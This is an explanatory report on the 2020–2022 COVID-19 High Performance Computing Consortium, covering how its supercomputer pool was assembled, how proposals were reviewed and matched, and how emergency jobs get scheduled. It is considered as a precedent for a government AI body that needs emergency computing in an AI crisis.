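# The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium as a precedent for emergency computing in an AI crisis

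## What was the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium?

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was a partnership of US government agencies, national laboratories, technology firms and universities that gave scientists free use of supercomputers during the pandemic. The White House announced it on 22 March 2020, eleven days after IBM began to explore the idea, and it stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022. It matched more than a hundred research projects with supercomputers, on topics ranging from the structure of the virus to the supply of medical equipment.

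Insiders wrote most accounts of the Consortium. The fullest is *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), whose authors all sat on its executive committee. Their counts of members and machines are probably reliable, but their judgements of how much the effort achieved need outside support.

### Supercomputers, and how researchers get time on them

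A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network so that they can work on one problem together. Each node has its own memory and processors. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Science 101*, newer machines combine CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run home computers, with GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Video games also use GPUs, and developers train and run most AI models on them. Supercomputers need their own buildings. Argonne's Aurora takes up the area of two basketball courts and draws as much power as thousands of homes. Administrators keep the hardware running, and resident scientists help remote users get their code to work on it.

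Operators rate a supercomputer by how many simple calculations, such as additions and multiplications, it can do in a second. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The Department of Energy, which owns the largest US machines, estimates that a modern personal computer does about 150 billion per second, so one petaflop equals roughly 6,700 PCs. No machine reached a petaflop until 2008.

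The rating depends on how long the numbers are. Supercomputer ratings count arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation often needs. AI work can use 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do more calculations on shorter numbers in the same time. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists Japan's Fugaku with a peak of 537 petaflops at 64 bits and 2,150 at 16 bits, four times as high. A petaflop figure for an AI data centre therefore can't be compared with one for a supercomputer without a conversion.

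Petaflops measure speed. To measure how much computing a project uses, most centres count node-hours, which Argonne LCRC, a computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, defines as the number of nodes multiplied by the hours they run. A job that occupies 100 nodes for ten hours uses 1,000 node-hours. Running all 4,608 nodes of Summit, the fastest supercomputer in the world in March 2020, for one day would use about 110,000. Node-hours are hard to compare between machines because nodes differ so much. One LCRC cluster has 128 processor cores in each node and another has 36. On Frontier, a newer machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a programmer can treat each node as holding eight GPUs, so a node-hour there is eight GPU-hours.

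Researchers normally compete for supercomputer time rather than pay for it. The main route to the largest US machines is INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that gives out up to 60 per cent of the node-hours on Frontier and Aurora, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). Panels of outside experts, one for each discipline, judge the science in teams' proposals over four months, and the computing centres separately check that each team's software is ready for the machine. In one recent round, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reported, 143 teams asked for more than 141 million node-hours, or about a million each. Successful teams get a grant of computing time, called an allocation. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives the expected size as 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, and teams may ask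 for one to three years to use them.

Researchers can also get computing time through smaller, quicker routes. The director of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility can award about a tenth of Frontier's hours at their discretion, typically in grants of 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours. In 2020, researchers used a project called XSEDE to apply for time on university machines funded by the National Science Foundation. XSEDE's online proposal system, XRAS, handled nearly 2,000 requests a year.

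An allocation gives a team a budget of computing time but doesn't reserve machines for it. The team's members still have to apply for accounts, submit their jobs and wait in a queue until enough nodes are free. The centre then deducts each job from the team's balance. NERSC's *Resource Usage*, the guide for users of another Department of Energy centre, describes a charge that rises with both the number of nodes and the running time. A few months of review at the start is tolerable for a three-year study of turbulence, but for someone who wanted to screen drugs against a new virus in March 2020, it would have lasted most of the first wave.

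### Who joined, and what they gave

The Consortium let researchers anywhere in the world apply for computing time from any of its members by sending one short proposal to one website. A panel reviewed each proposal and matched it with a suitable machine. The White House described itself, the Department of Energy and IBM as the leaders. Brase and colleagues add the National Science Foundation, whose XSEDE staff set up the proposal system. Dario Gil, then director of IBM Research, was the chair, and Barbara Helland of the Department of Energy was the executive director. The board, listed by name in the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Who We Are*, also had seats for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA and two universities.

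The founding members included those four firms, IBM, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, NASA, the National Science Foundation and five Department of Energy laboratories: Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia work on nuclear weapons.

The launch statement, *IBM Helps Bring Supercomputers Into the Global Fight Against COVID-19* (Gil, 2020), reported 16 systems with a combined total of more than 330 petaflops and 34,000 GPUs. By November 2020, the consortium had 43 members, 600 petaflops and more than 90 projects under way, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). New members included the chip makers AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, more American universities, and national computing centres in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland,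 Sweden and the United Kingdom.

After those eight months the pool more or less stopped growing. *COVID-19 HPC Consortium reflects on past year* (Thomas, 2021) lists the same 43 members and 600 petaflops in April 2021, by then serving scientists in 17 countries. Projects continued to accumulate, and Brase and colleagues count more than 115 by November 2021. The Consortium's website, as its managers left it after May 2022, lists 114 projects, 42 members, 603 petaflops and 49,800 GPUs. Nobody seems to have explained these small differences, which matter little.

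The 600 petaflops were not all reserved for COVID-19 research. At launch, members offered access to "portions of" the 16 systems, according to Route Fifty's *HPC resources for COVID-19 research* (2020), and the rest of each machine continued its usual work. The total is based on the machines' peak speeds, but it does not count every machine in full. The catalogue lists Summit at its full 200 petaflops, but the total cannot also include Fugaku's full 537, since the two together would exceed it. Fugaku's Japanese operators had brought only about 89 petaflops into service early for the pandemic. It is unclear how much computing the projects used. Brase and colleagues concede that the Consortium never had time to connect its members' accounts to a common system, from which it could have learned this.

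Capacity was also concentrated in a few machines. The Department of Energy's *Supercomputing and Exascale* gives Summit's peak as 200 petaflops, which was about three-fifths of the pool's capacity at launch. Summit's 4,608 nodes held six GPUs each, nearly 28,000 in all, or four-fifths of Gil's 34,000. The nuclear weapons laboratories contributed ten machines with a combined capacity of roughly 32 petaflops, 23 of which came from one machine. The smallest entry in the final catalogue is a two-node NASA system with less than a six-thousandth of Summit's speed. The size of such a pool therefore depends far more on whether the owners of the two or three largest machines take part than on the number of systems or members.

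The whole pool was modest by current standards. Frontier and Aurora are exascale machines, meaning each can exceed 1,000 petaflops. Either one is rated higher than everything the 43 members offered in 2020 and 2021 combined.

Some members gave little or no machine time. Intel offered engineers and free licences for its programming tools. NVIDIA provided specialists to speed up other people's code, as well as time on one of its own machines. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave researchers access to their commercial clouds, where they could use part of a very large data centre instead of a single supercomputer. The Consortium also had nine affiliates, mostly small software companies, which supplied services and advice but did not have to provide computers. MathWorks, for example, gave projects free use of MATLAB. Technical help was useful because many medical researchers had never used a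 supercomputer, and a team could not use its computing time if its program would not run.

Although large on paper, the Consortium had no budget of its own, bought no machines and did no research. Its members lent time on computers they already owned, and staff reviewed proposals and set up accounts on top of their ordinary jobs. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy, proposed a permanent successor in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The council attributed the Consortium's fast launch largely to existing investments and a shared sense of urgency, and acknowledged that the effort had strained staff and delayed other research. In *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion article in Scientific American, the Consortium's leaders similarly credited decades of earlier spending on machines and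 networks. They were arguing for more such spending, but their claim fits the facts, since the pool could not have been assembled in a week without existing machines such as Summit.

### Surge compute and government AI bodies

The Consortium supplied surge compute, which is computing capacity that an organisation does not normally have but can use for a limited time in an emergency. A university biology group in March 2020 had no claim on the Summit supercomputer and would not have needed one in an ordinary year. It needed a great deal of computing, but only for some weeks or months. Buying hardware makes little sense in that situation, because it would arrive late and then stand idle. Borrowing makes more sense, provided that somebody has machines to lend and will either keep some capacity spare or postpone other work.

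A government AI body is a state organisation that tests advanced AI models to find out what they can do and how they might cause harm. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Both are small compared with the companies whose models they test.

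One of these bodies might face an AI crisis in which an AI system, or somebody's misuse of one, threatens serious harm and officials have only days to learn what the system can do and what might stop it. The body may then need far more computing than it has, as the biologists did, and the machines would again belong to national laboratories and technology firms. Could a pool like the Consortium serve it? The users of 2020 ran scientific software, agreed to publish what they found and had no reason to investigate the lenders of the computers. A government AI body would mostly want chips suited to AI, and might have to keep both the model and the findings secret. It would also be examining some of the likely lenders, since Google and Microsoft, which gave free cloud time in 2020, develop advanced AI models.

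## How was it set up in under two weeks?

IBM, the White House and the Department of Energy went from a first conversation to a presidential announcement in eleven days, and the first project started four days later. They could move this quickly mainly because the machines, the software for handling applications and most of the working relationships already existed, as did several smaller schemes for giving computing time to coronavirus researchers.

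### What was already running

Oak Ridge put its first COVID-19 project on Summit at the beginning of February, according to the data-centre magazine DCD. Jeremy Smith, a biophysicist there, and Micholas Smith, a postdoctoral researcher, simulated more than 8,000 compounds to find ones that might stop the virus from infecting cells. They posted their results in mid-February, and the press coverage helped create the conditions for the Consortium.

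On 5 March the National Science Foundation offered researchers the use of its own machines, including Frontera, the fastest on any American campus. Manish Parashar, who ran the foundation's computing office, told Gibson, in *Why are supercomputers so important for COVID-19 research?*, that the offer covered all of its computing resources and took effect immediately. NSF's *Provisioning Advanced Cyberinfrastructure to Further Research on the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) set narrower terms. Applicants had to contact a programme officer and then write a grant proposal, either for work on data and software or, under a companion letter, for non-medical research such as modelling the spread of the virus. A chemist who wanted only computer time to screen drugs would probably have struggled to qualify.

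The Department of Energy was meanwhile planning a National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, a single point of contact through which researchers could reach experts and equipment at all 17 of the department's laboratories, including X-ray sources and gene sequencers as well as supercomputers. The department's *National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory* (2021) dates its start to March 2020, but AIP's *DOE Launches 'Virtual' National Lab to Counter Coronavirus* (2020) reports that the department announced it only on 16 April. The money came from the CARES Act, a relief law of 27 March that gave the department's laboratories $99.5 million for coronavirus research and for running their facilities. The virtual laboratory was therefore probably still a plan when the Consortium opened.

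Technology firms had their own programmes. Brase and colleagues list $20 million in cloud credits that Google offered through the Harvard Global Health Institute, a Microsoft grant to the University of Washington School of Medicine, and an Amazon initiative on diagnostic tests. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had opened its AiMOS supercomputer to COVID-19 researchers. NASA's computing centres were studying how far air pollution had fallen as airlines cancelled flights.

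Brase and colleagues describe these efforts as independent and ad hoc. That description helps justify the consortium, so they had an interest in giving it, but their list supports it. A biologist looking for a supercomputer in early March would have had to know which of half a dozen organisations to ask, and each had its own rules.

### From first talks to first project

On Wednesday 11 March, Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, met representatives of Amazon, Cisco, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's parent company to discuss a coordinated response to the virus (SiliconANGLE, *Major tech firms meet with White House to discuss coronavirus response*, 2020). IBM held its first talks about organising the owners of supercomputers that day and the next, according to Brase and colleagues.

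It isn't clear whose idea the Consortium was. Brase and colleagues credit Dario Gil of IBM. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020), which drew on an interview with an Amazon vice-president, traces the idea to a White House roundtable on 11 March that Amazon attended. Both accounts could be true, since IBM was also there.

Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, Michael Rosenfield, a vice-president at IBM Research, approached the Argonne, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge national laboratories, MIT and Rensselaer. The laboratories mattered most, because the Department of Energy then operated four of the world's ten fastest computers, including the top two. That Sunday, Kratsios and other officials met Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft again, with 45 people taking part, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFF Health News' *Tech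 Giants Get Onboard To Help With Developing Pandemic Strategies*. By Monday IBM and its partners had a plan to pool time on their machines and give it away.

Gil phoned Kratsios on Tuesday 17 March. Kratsios assigned Jake Taylor, who coordinated quantum computing policy at the White House, to build the partnership with Rosenfield. Kratsios also told Paul Dabbar, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, who put Barbara Helland and Thuc Hoang in charge of the department's side. Hoang ran computing for the nuclear weapons laboratories. Taylor then contacted Parashar, who suggested using XSEDE and its proposal system, XRAS, to take the applications.

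By Wednesday night Taylor had a short written plan and a deadline of the following Monday, according to Taylor's account in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*. On Thursday 19 March Taylor and Parashar recruited John Towns, the head of XSEDE, and Taylor negotiated with the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and NASA over the use of government computers. Gil writes in Scientific American's *Inside the Global Race to Fight COVID-19 Using the World's Fastest Supercomputers* that the organisers set up two committees the same day, one to judge proposals and one to match them with computers. The other founding members joined before the launch.

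On Sunday 22 March Towns's team had the application system working, and the president announced the Consortium at that evening's coronavirus briefing (White House, 2020). Brase and colleagues say the Consortium was "luckily" ready. Its membership list was not quite settled. The president and the Department of Energy's *President Trump Announces New Effort to Unleash U.S. Supercomputing Resources* (2020) both left out Hewlett Packard Enterprise, but the White House's written statement included it.

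The website opened on Monday 23 March. The first proposal arrived on Tuesday, and the first project started on Thursday 26 March.

### Why it went so fast

XSEDE saved the organisers the most work. Its proposal system, XRAS, already had online forms and a way to send proposals to reviewers, and experienced staff ran it. XRAS had replaced a system that dated from 2001. Towns and James Brase of Lawrence Livermore, with help from two IBM colleagues, had to write new guidance for applicants, describe the available machines and put up a website. Parashar told Gibson that the XSEDE team basically built the portal in a weekend. That is believable only because the foundation had spent nearly two decades paying for XRAS and its predecessor.

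The organisers also left each computer's owner in charge of it. Taylor describes the Consortium as a fast track into procedures that each owner already had. Once the matching committee had paired a project with a machine, the researcher arranged accounts and conditions of use directly with the owner, so the organisers never had to write a common security policy or user agreement for more than a dozen institutions. Brase and colleagues had expected these arrangements to be slow, because they were the only step that involved signing anything. Staff at the host sites gave the requests priority, and the step typically took a day or two.

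Taylor thinks that trust explains most of the speed. An earlier partnership between government and industry that Taylor helped to create, the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, took three years of meetings, informal agreements and legislation. In March 2020 the White House had recently finished updating a 2015 federal supercomputing strategy, so Taylor's office already knew the main people in agencies and firms. IBM had its own ties to the laboratories, and Dabbar says in Science Node's *A problem for humankind* that the company was one of the department's major partners in building supercomputers. Gil also sat on the president's council of science advisers, which must have made it easier to reach Kratsios by phone.

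Taylor was arguing for government support of such networks, so the emphasis on trust is predictable. It has some support from the experience of later members, who took weeks or months to join when the founders had taken days. Dell began joining in April and needed about a month, Nextgov reported. The State Department opened talks with Japan in mid-April, and the Fugaku supercomputer joined in late June. Other things also slowed these two cases. By then the Consortium had a membership committee, the White House vetted applicants, and Fugaku's operators had not finished installing the machine.

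The White House could bring in organisations that IBM could not easily have recruited alone. IBM competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud customers, and it had no authority over federal agencies. Kratsios had met all three companies twice in the week before Gil's call. NASA's head of supercomputing told Nextgov that the agency's invitation came from the White House science office. Dabbar told DCD that government agencies and universities worked together all the time, but that getting companies to contribute without contracts or payment "has not been the normal interaction". The president's announcement probably also helped, because it offered publicity to organisations that had joined by Sunday night.

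Dabbar said at a briefing on 24 March that the plan was to reallocate computing time and expertise rather than acquire new systems (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium*, 2020). In *Running with the Speed of Science in the Race Against COVID-19*, Dabbar (2020) put the commercial cost of the pooled resources at more than $1 billion.

NASA already reserved part of its supercomputing capacity for national priorities outside its own missions, and it made that whole reserve available. This was the closest thing the consortium had to surge compute planned in advance. Most other owners had to find room on machines already in use.

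### A statement of intent in place of contracts

The founders signed no formal legal agreements with each other. Brase and colleagues say that all of them instead accepted a simple statement of intent, which covered three matters:

- **Cost.** Members would provide computing facilities and expertise to COVID-19 researchers free of charge.
- **Risk and liability.** Each member took part at its own risk, and none would be liable to the others. If a project failed or a machine broke down, in other words, a member would bear its own losses and could not recover them from its partners.
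- **Independence.** Members had no intention of influencing or restricting one another. That presumably reassured companies that were about to cooperate with their competitors.

Lawyers could accept this in a few days, probably because it required so little. Brase and colleagues mention no minimum contribution. In early July, after Fugaku had joined, the Energy Department was still waiting to hear how much of the machine its operators would make available, a department official told Nextgov. Each machine's owner set specific terms once a project had been chosen for that machine, as Dabbar explained in insideHPC's *Under Secretary Paul Dabbar on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium* (2020).

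Without contracts, the Consortium could support only research that its users were free to publish, which kept out much commercial drug development. The statement also gave members no remedy if one of them broke a promise, though Brase and colleagues don't report that any did.

### How fast was it really?

The founders' claims about speed depend on where they start counting. Taylor counts five days from the White House's first involvement to the announcement. Brase and colleagues say "within one week", though their own chronology begins on 11 March, eleven days before the launch and fifteen before the first project. Each figure is correct for its starting point, and all are very short by government standards.

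A researcher would care more about the wait between applying and computing, which was two days for the first project. Thomas Cheatham, a University of Utah professor who had no part in running the Consortium, applied on the last Sunday in March and had approval by Tuesday. Dabbar told DCD that submission, peer review and selection of a grant usually took about three months. Cheatham told Nextgov that the Consortium's real help was "the ready and immediate access to the resources". His account is good evidence for the speed of approval, but he had used large allocations on National Science Foundation machines for years, and a less experienced team would have needed longer to do anything useful with the machine.

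The number of projects grew more slowly. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. According to Department of Energy slides, the Consortium reached 50 active projects on 15 May, nearly eight weeks after its launch. It eventually supported more than twice that number.

The organisers worked very fast once they began, but they began late. Oak Ridge had a COVID-19 project on Summit at the start of February, so some people could see the value of such work about seven weeks before the pool opened. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), an outside view of the Consortium, credits it with showing the value of advanced computing but describes it as an ad hoc effort that took significant work to establish, and warns that any delay can be critical in a pandemic. With a standing arrangement, the White House could have opened the pool in February.

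### What did it add?

Some of the science would have gone ahead without the Consortium. The Smiths had done their drug screening on Summit before the Consortium existed. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) offered COVID-19 researchers the same machines through the Consortium, XSEDE's ordinary process and its own discretionary grants. It also set aside 40 per cent of one machine, Bridges, for simulations of national importance. PSC's *University of Virginia Simulating COVID-19 Interventions on Bridges* lists the Consortium's projects separately from those simulations.

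Users' praise should be read with some caution for the same reason. Two NASA scientists told Nextgov that they probably could not have carried out their study of genetics and disease severity without the Consortium's resources, but they ran it on a NASA supercomputer. Many aerospace and climate projects use that machine, so the scientists might not have got time on it otherwise, but it is unclear whether arranging this took a 43-member partnership.

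The Consortium most clearly helped people who did not already know whom to ask for computing time, because a single proposal could now reach firms and weapons laboratories they had never dealt with. Gil told Nextgov that by July about a quarter of proposals came from outside the United States. The Consortium also drew in more computers. More than a dozen organisations asked to join within a week of the announcement, according to insideHPC. Some of them might never have set up a scheme of their own.

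Nobody seems to have asked the project teams what they would have done without the Consortium, so the size of the gain is a matter of judgement. There is little evidence, but Cheatham's remark and the overlap at Pittsburgh both suggest that the Consortium did more to make computing easy to get than to increase the total amount.

### Luck and preparation

Much of the speed was luck. Gil happened to be a presidential adviser, and IBM was a supplier to the laboratories with the biggest machines. Taylor says that many people in the field had expected the Trump administration to drop the supercomputing strategy, which President Obama had started by executive order. If it had, Taylor's office would have had fewer contacts.

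The consortium's greatest luck was that everyone wanted the same thing. Taylor found on first volunteering that "everyone wanted to help". A Google Cloud manager told DCD that in the early weeks the company put serving researchers ahead of business. No member stood to lose money or reputation from what the researchers might discover. Under those conditions, a statement of intent with no penalties was enough, but it probably would not have worked otherwise.

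Governments could prepare much of the rest in advance. Brase and colleagues would have liked standing staff to run applications, advance permission to use government supercomputers, and existing agreements with health agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's slides add data-sharing agreements and intellectual property policies. *Pandemic Informatics* recommends keeping experts in software, data and system operations on call. None of this is technically difficult, and XRAS is already in place. ACCESS, the programme that replaced XSEDE, still runs it, and it is used by the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives AI researchers computing time.

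Relationships take more upkeep than software, because officials leave and administrations change. Taylor proposes that government keep bringing agencies and competing firms together between crises, but this can't guarantee goodwill in the next one. If some owners had been reluctant in March 2020, the White House would have needed contracts or legal powers that were already in force. Three years of work on the quantum consortium suggest that the White House would have had little chance of negotiating them in a week.

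## How did it decide who got computing time, and at whose expense?

Researchers applied to the Consortium for computing time by submitting a description of no more than two pages. One committee judged the science, and another chose a machine. The machine's owner then had to find time for the work, often by making scientists in other fields wait.

### From proposal to machine

Gerardo Cisneros of the University of North Texas, one of the early applicants, wanted to simulate two of the virus's proteins to improve drugs that might act on them. The project was under way on Summit by late April 2020.

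The application was short by the standards of the field. MICDE's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a notice for researchers at the University of Michigan, gave the two-page limit. Applicants submitted their descriptions through XRAS, and the guidance they read, according to Brase and colleagues, listed five criteria:

- the potential benefit to the COVID-19 response
- the feasibility of the technical approach
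- the need for a supercomputer
- the team's knowledge and experience of supercomputing
- the amount of computing the project would take

Brase and colleagues don't explain how reviewers weighed their criteria against each other. NERSC told applicants in *COVID-19 HPC Consortium* that the panel would choose projects for their public health benefits, with an emphasis on rapid results.

The criterion on experience must have counted against newcomers, who had the most to gain from a single point of entry. It is still easy to defend, because a team that cannot get its program to run wastes the computing time it receives. *COVID-19 Efforts at OLCF* (Tourassi, 2020), a briefing for the Department of Energy's scientific advisers, covers six COVID-19 projects at Oak Ridge, four of which had come at least partly through the Consortium. Scientists at Oak Ridge or Argonne led three of those four, and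 Cisneros led the other. Four projects are too few to prove much, and experienced users were always likely to apply first.

A scientific review subcommittee of specialists from many research organisations read each proposal. It passed the ones it liked to a computing matching subcommittee, made up of representatives of the members with machines to lend. Applicants could ask for a particular supercomputer or cloud service, for instance because their software already ran on it, and the matching subcommittee assigned them that one or another that suited the work. John Towns of XSEDE and James Brase of Lawrence Livermore led both subcommittees. This probably saved time, but it also meant that the same two people oversaw both the scientific review and the allocation of machines.

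The host site's own checks came last. Oak Ridge put all its COVID-19 proposals through its director's discretionary programme, whether they came from the Consortium or directly from researchers. It accepted the Consortium's scientific review in place of its own, but still required a user agreement with the researcher's institution and an export-control check. A typical award was 50,000 to 100,000 node-hours, equivalent to about half a day to a day of the whole machine, and researchers had until 30 September to use it. Oak Ridge asked Consortium teams for weekly progress reports instead of its usual quarterly ones.

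Signing up at the host site usually took a day or two. A host could presumably have refused a project at this stage, since it had promised no fixed amount of computing time and its ordinary rules still applied. Brase and colleagues mention no refusals.

Ordinary reviews cover broadly similar questions but take much longer than the Consortium's did. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people at seven British organisations that run or fund research computing. Some of the services take months to move from a call for proposals to an award, and operators estimate that an allocation review takes 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science separately from the computing, much as the Consortium did. The Consortium saved time by keeping proposals short and dealing with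 each one as it arrived instead of collecting them for a deadline.

### The committees above

A science and computing executive committee ran the Consortium from day to day. It oversaw both subcommittees, tracked projects' progress and maintained the website. Its members came from IBM, the Department of Energy, Lawrence Livermore, the National Science Foundation and the University of Illinois, where Towns worked.

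This committee answered to an executive board, led by Dario Gil, that had the final say on everything. The board met weekly at first and later monthly to review progress, set the general direction and vote on new members. An organisation applying to join had to describe what it would provide for free and name the experts who would help researchers use it. The White House vetted the request, and the executive committee then made a recommendation to the board. Barbara Helland of the Department of Energy and Manish Parashar of the National Science Foundation sat on both bodies, so the committee reported partly to its own members.

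The board represented computer owners and funders. No health agency had a seat on it, although benefit to the COVID-19 response was the first review criterion. A specialist in protein simulation can judge whether a simulation will work, but is less likely to know what a hospital or drug regulator needs that month. The National Science and Technology Council later concluded that the Consortium should have coordinated its priorities and reviews earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

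### How many proposals succeeded

The Consortium had reviewed more than 200 proposals by the time its leaders wrote their account. About half had arrived in the first seven weeks, by 9 May 2020, and the rest came in at an average of little more than one a week.

Approvals lagged somewhat behind proposals. The Consortium received its fiftieth proposal on 15 April, and Tourassi counted 27 selected projects on 23 April. It received its hundredth on 9 May, and the Department of Energy counted 50 active projects on 15 May. The Consortium eventually supported more than 115 projects.

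The consortium accepted about 57 per cent of proposals (115 of 200). Slightly earlier figures from the National Science and Technology Council, more than 100 projects from more than 180 proposals, give 56 per cent. Both sources give only minimums for these numbers, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower.

The rate does not show how strict the reviewers were or how scarce computing was. Brase and colleagues do not break down the rejections. Reviewers may have turned a proposal away because the science was weak, because an ordinary server would have done the job, or because no suitable machine was free. Some teams may have withdrawn, or been rejected once and accepted later. The rate also counts proposals, not computing time, so a team that received a tenth of the time it wanted would count as a success. Nobody recorded the teams that never applied, including companies that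 could not accept the rule that all work must be publishable.

The standard also changed, so a proposal that passed in April 2020 might have failed a year later. The Consortium later focused on projects that could have an effect within six months, and it particularly wanted work in areas such as patients' responses to the virus, combinations of existing drugs, and mutations.

Not all 115 projects were new. Tourassi's briefing attributes Jeremy Smith's screening of 8,000 compounds to the Consortium, but Smith had finished that work on Summit a month before the Consortium existed. The project presumably joined to continue its work. It is unknown how many others did the same.

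### Making room on a full machine

Approved teams still had to wait in each machine's queue, where a program called a scheduler decides which job starts next. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026), a review by practitioners from several countries, reports that waits range from minutes to weeks. Centres like long queues because a scheduler with plenty of jobs to choose from can keep the machine full. The review says that utilisation above 95 per cent is common, and that centres use such figures to justify the machine's cost to their funders.

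Slurm, the most widely used scheduler, ranks waiting jobs by a score rather than simply by order of arrival. According to Zachariadis and colleagues, the score rises the longer a job waits and falls if its owner has recently used a lot of the machine. It also depends on the job's size and the class of service its owner is entitled to. Administrators set the weight of each factor, so they can favour emergency work by creating a special class with a very large weight.

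Priority matters only on a busy machine. Zachariadis and colleagues replayed the job records of Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University, under several scheduling rules. Anvil was only about a quarter full in those records, and the choice of rule barely changed waiting times. On a machine that is 95 per cent full, moving any job forward delays someone else's.

Urgent computing means running a job ahead of the normal queue because its result is worthless if late. The idea is much older than the pandemic. *SPRUCE*, by Beckman, Nadella and colleagues, described a system that several American academic centres had installed by about 2007. The system copied the priority telephone service that lets hospital managers and fire chiefs make calls when the lines are jammed. Trusted scientists held "right-of-way tokens", 16-character codes that could fit on a printed card. Entering a code opened a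 session, typically of 4 to 24 hours, in which the holder and named colleagues could mark their jobs as critical, high or important.

Each centre decided how to respond. Beckman and colleagues set out four possible responses, which differ mainly in what happens to the jobs already on the machine.

| Response | Jobs already running | Start of the urgent job |
|---|---|---|
| Put it next in line | Finish normally | When enough nodes come free, possibly hours or days later |
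| Suspend the running jobs | Pause in memory and resume later, though some may fail | Almost at once |
| Save and stop them | Write their state to disk and restart later | After the save, which can take 30 minutes or more |
| Kill them | Lose their unsaved work | Within minutes |

The last three are forms of pre-emption, which means stopping or pausing one job to make way for another. Beckman and colleagues noted that most supercomputers of the time could no longer suspend jobs reliably, and that killing them would infuriate users. The tokens determined who could claim priority, but in practice every centre chose the mildest option, which was to put the job next in line without freeing any nodes. They did this for all three levels of urgency, so a "critical" job got the same treatment as an "important" one and might still wait for days.

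A centre can avoid interrupting anyone by reserving nodes in advance. Reservations work well for planned events, such as an experiment with a fixed date, but poorly for unforeseen emergencies. The alternative is to leave some nodes idle all the time. Reuther and colleagues report that practitioners fairly consistently think setting aside less than 10 per cent of nodes is enough for most interactive users, who work with a program while it runs instead of leaving it in a queue. They also report that practitioners argue about whether 10 per cent is enough.

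Keeping part of a supercomputer in reserve is probably not a good way to prepare for a large emergency. Frontera, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), had 8,008 main nodes in 2020. A 10 per cent reserve would have left about 800 of them idle in quiet years, denying other scientists about 7 million node-hours a year. COVID-19 work used about 30 per cent of the machine's time for six months, equal to about 2,400 nodes, so the reserve would have covered only a third of the need.

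Interruptible jobs look like a better option. Users who agree to let the centre stop their jobs get a discount or a higher place in the queue, and the nodes stay busy until there is an emergency. Beckman and colleagues suggested such discounts nearly twenty years ago, along with refunds, extra time and priority for anyone whose job a centre had stopped. Adoption has been slow. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen that runs about 3.5 million jobs a year, has begun trying interruptible jobs, but its users rarely choose them and the centre is still looking for incentives.

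Priority in the queue also does little for a team whose software isn't ready. Users of the token system had to have accounts already, and its designers wanted them to test their programs regularly on the machines they might need. Such preparation helped one team in 2025, when a power cut shut down most of NERSC's supercomputers while one of them was analysing data for the team's running experiment at an X-ray laser in California. The team had packaged its software to run at several centres, so it moved its data to Oak Ridge and resumed the analysis about an hour after the failure. Slow storage can still delay a prepared team. Reuther and colleagues warn that storage shared with other users can sometimes run up to 100 times slower than expected.

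Most of the Consortium's users did not need computing time within hours. A tornado forecast is worthless after a few hours, but a drug-screening project that would run for months could wait a day in the queue. Months of review would have been harder to accommodate. The Consortium therefore concentrated on quick approval and left job scheduling to each host. Oak Ridge already had scheduler settings for urgent jobs on Summit in 2019, and NERSC provided dedicated resources for COVID-19 work. A government AI body with only days to test a model would depend much more on job scheduling, which the Consortium never standardised.

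### Who gave up their time

The National Science and Technology Council said that the effort had overworked staff and delayed other research, and that it might affect the country's long-term competitiveness. But the council gave no figures for the delays, and it had a reason to stress the damage because it was arguing for a permanent reserve with 20 per cent extra capacity. Evidence from individual centres is better, and it shows that the burden varied widely.

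Frontera's users gave up the most, as far as anyone has reported. Dan Stanzione, who directed the Frontera project and sat on the Consortium's board, told them in *Frontera User’s Meeting Welcome and Intro* (2021) that emergency COVID-19 work had taken about 30 per cent of the machine's time between March and August 2020. The figure covers all of the centre's COVID-19 work, including projects that did not come from the Consortium.

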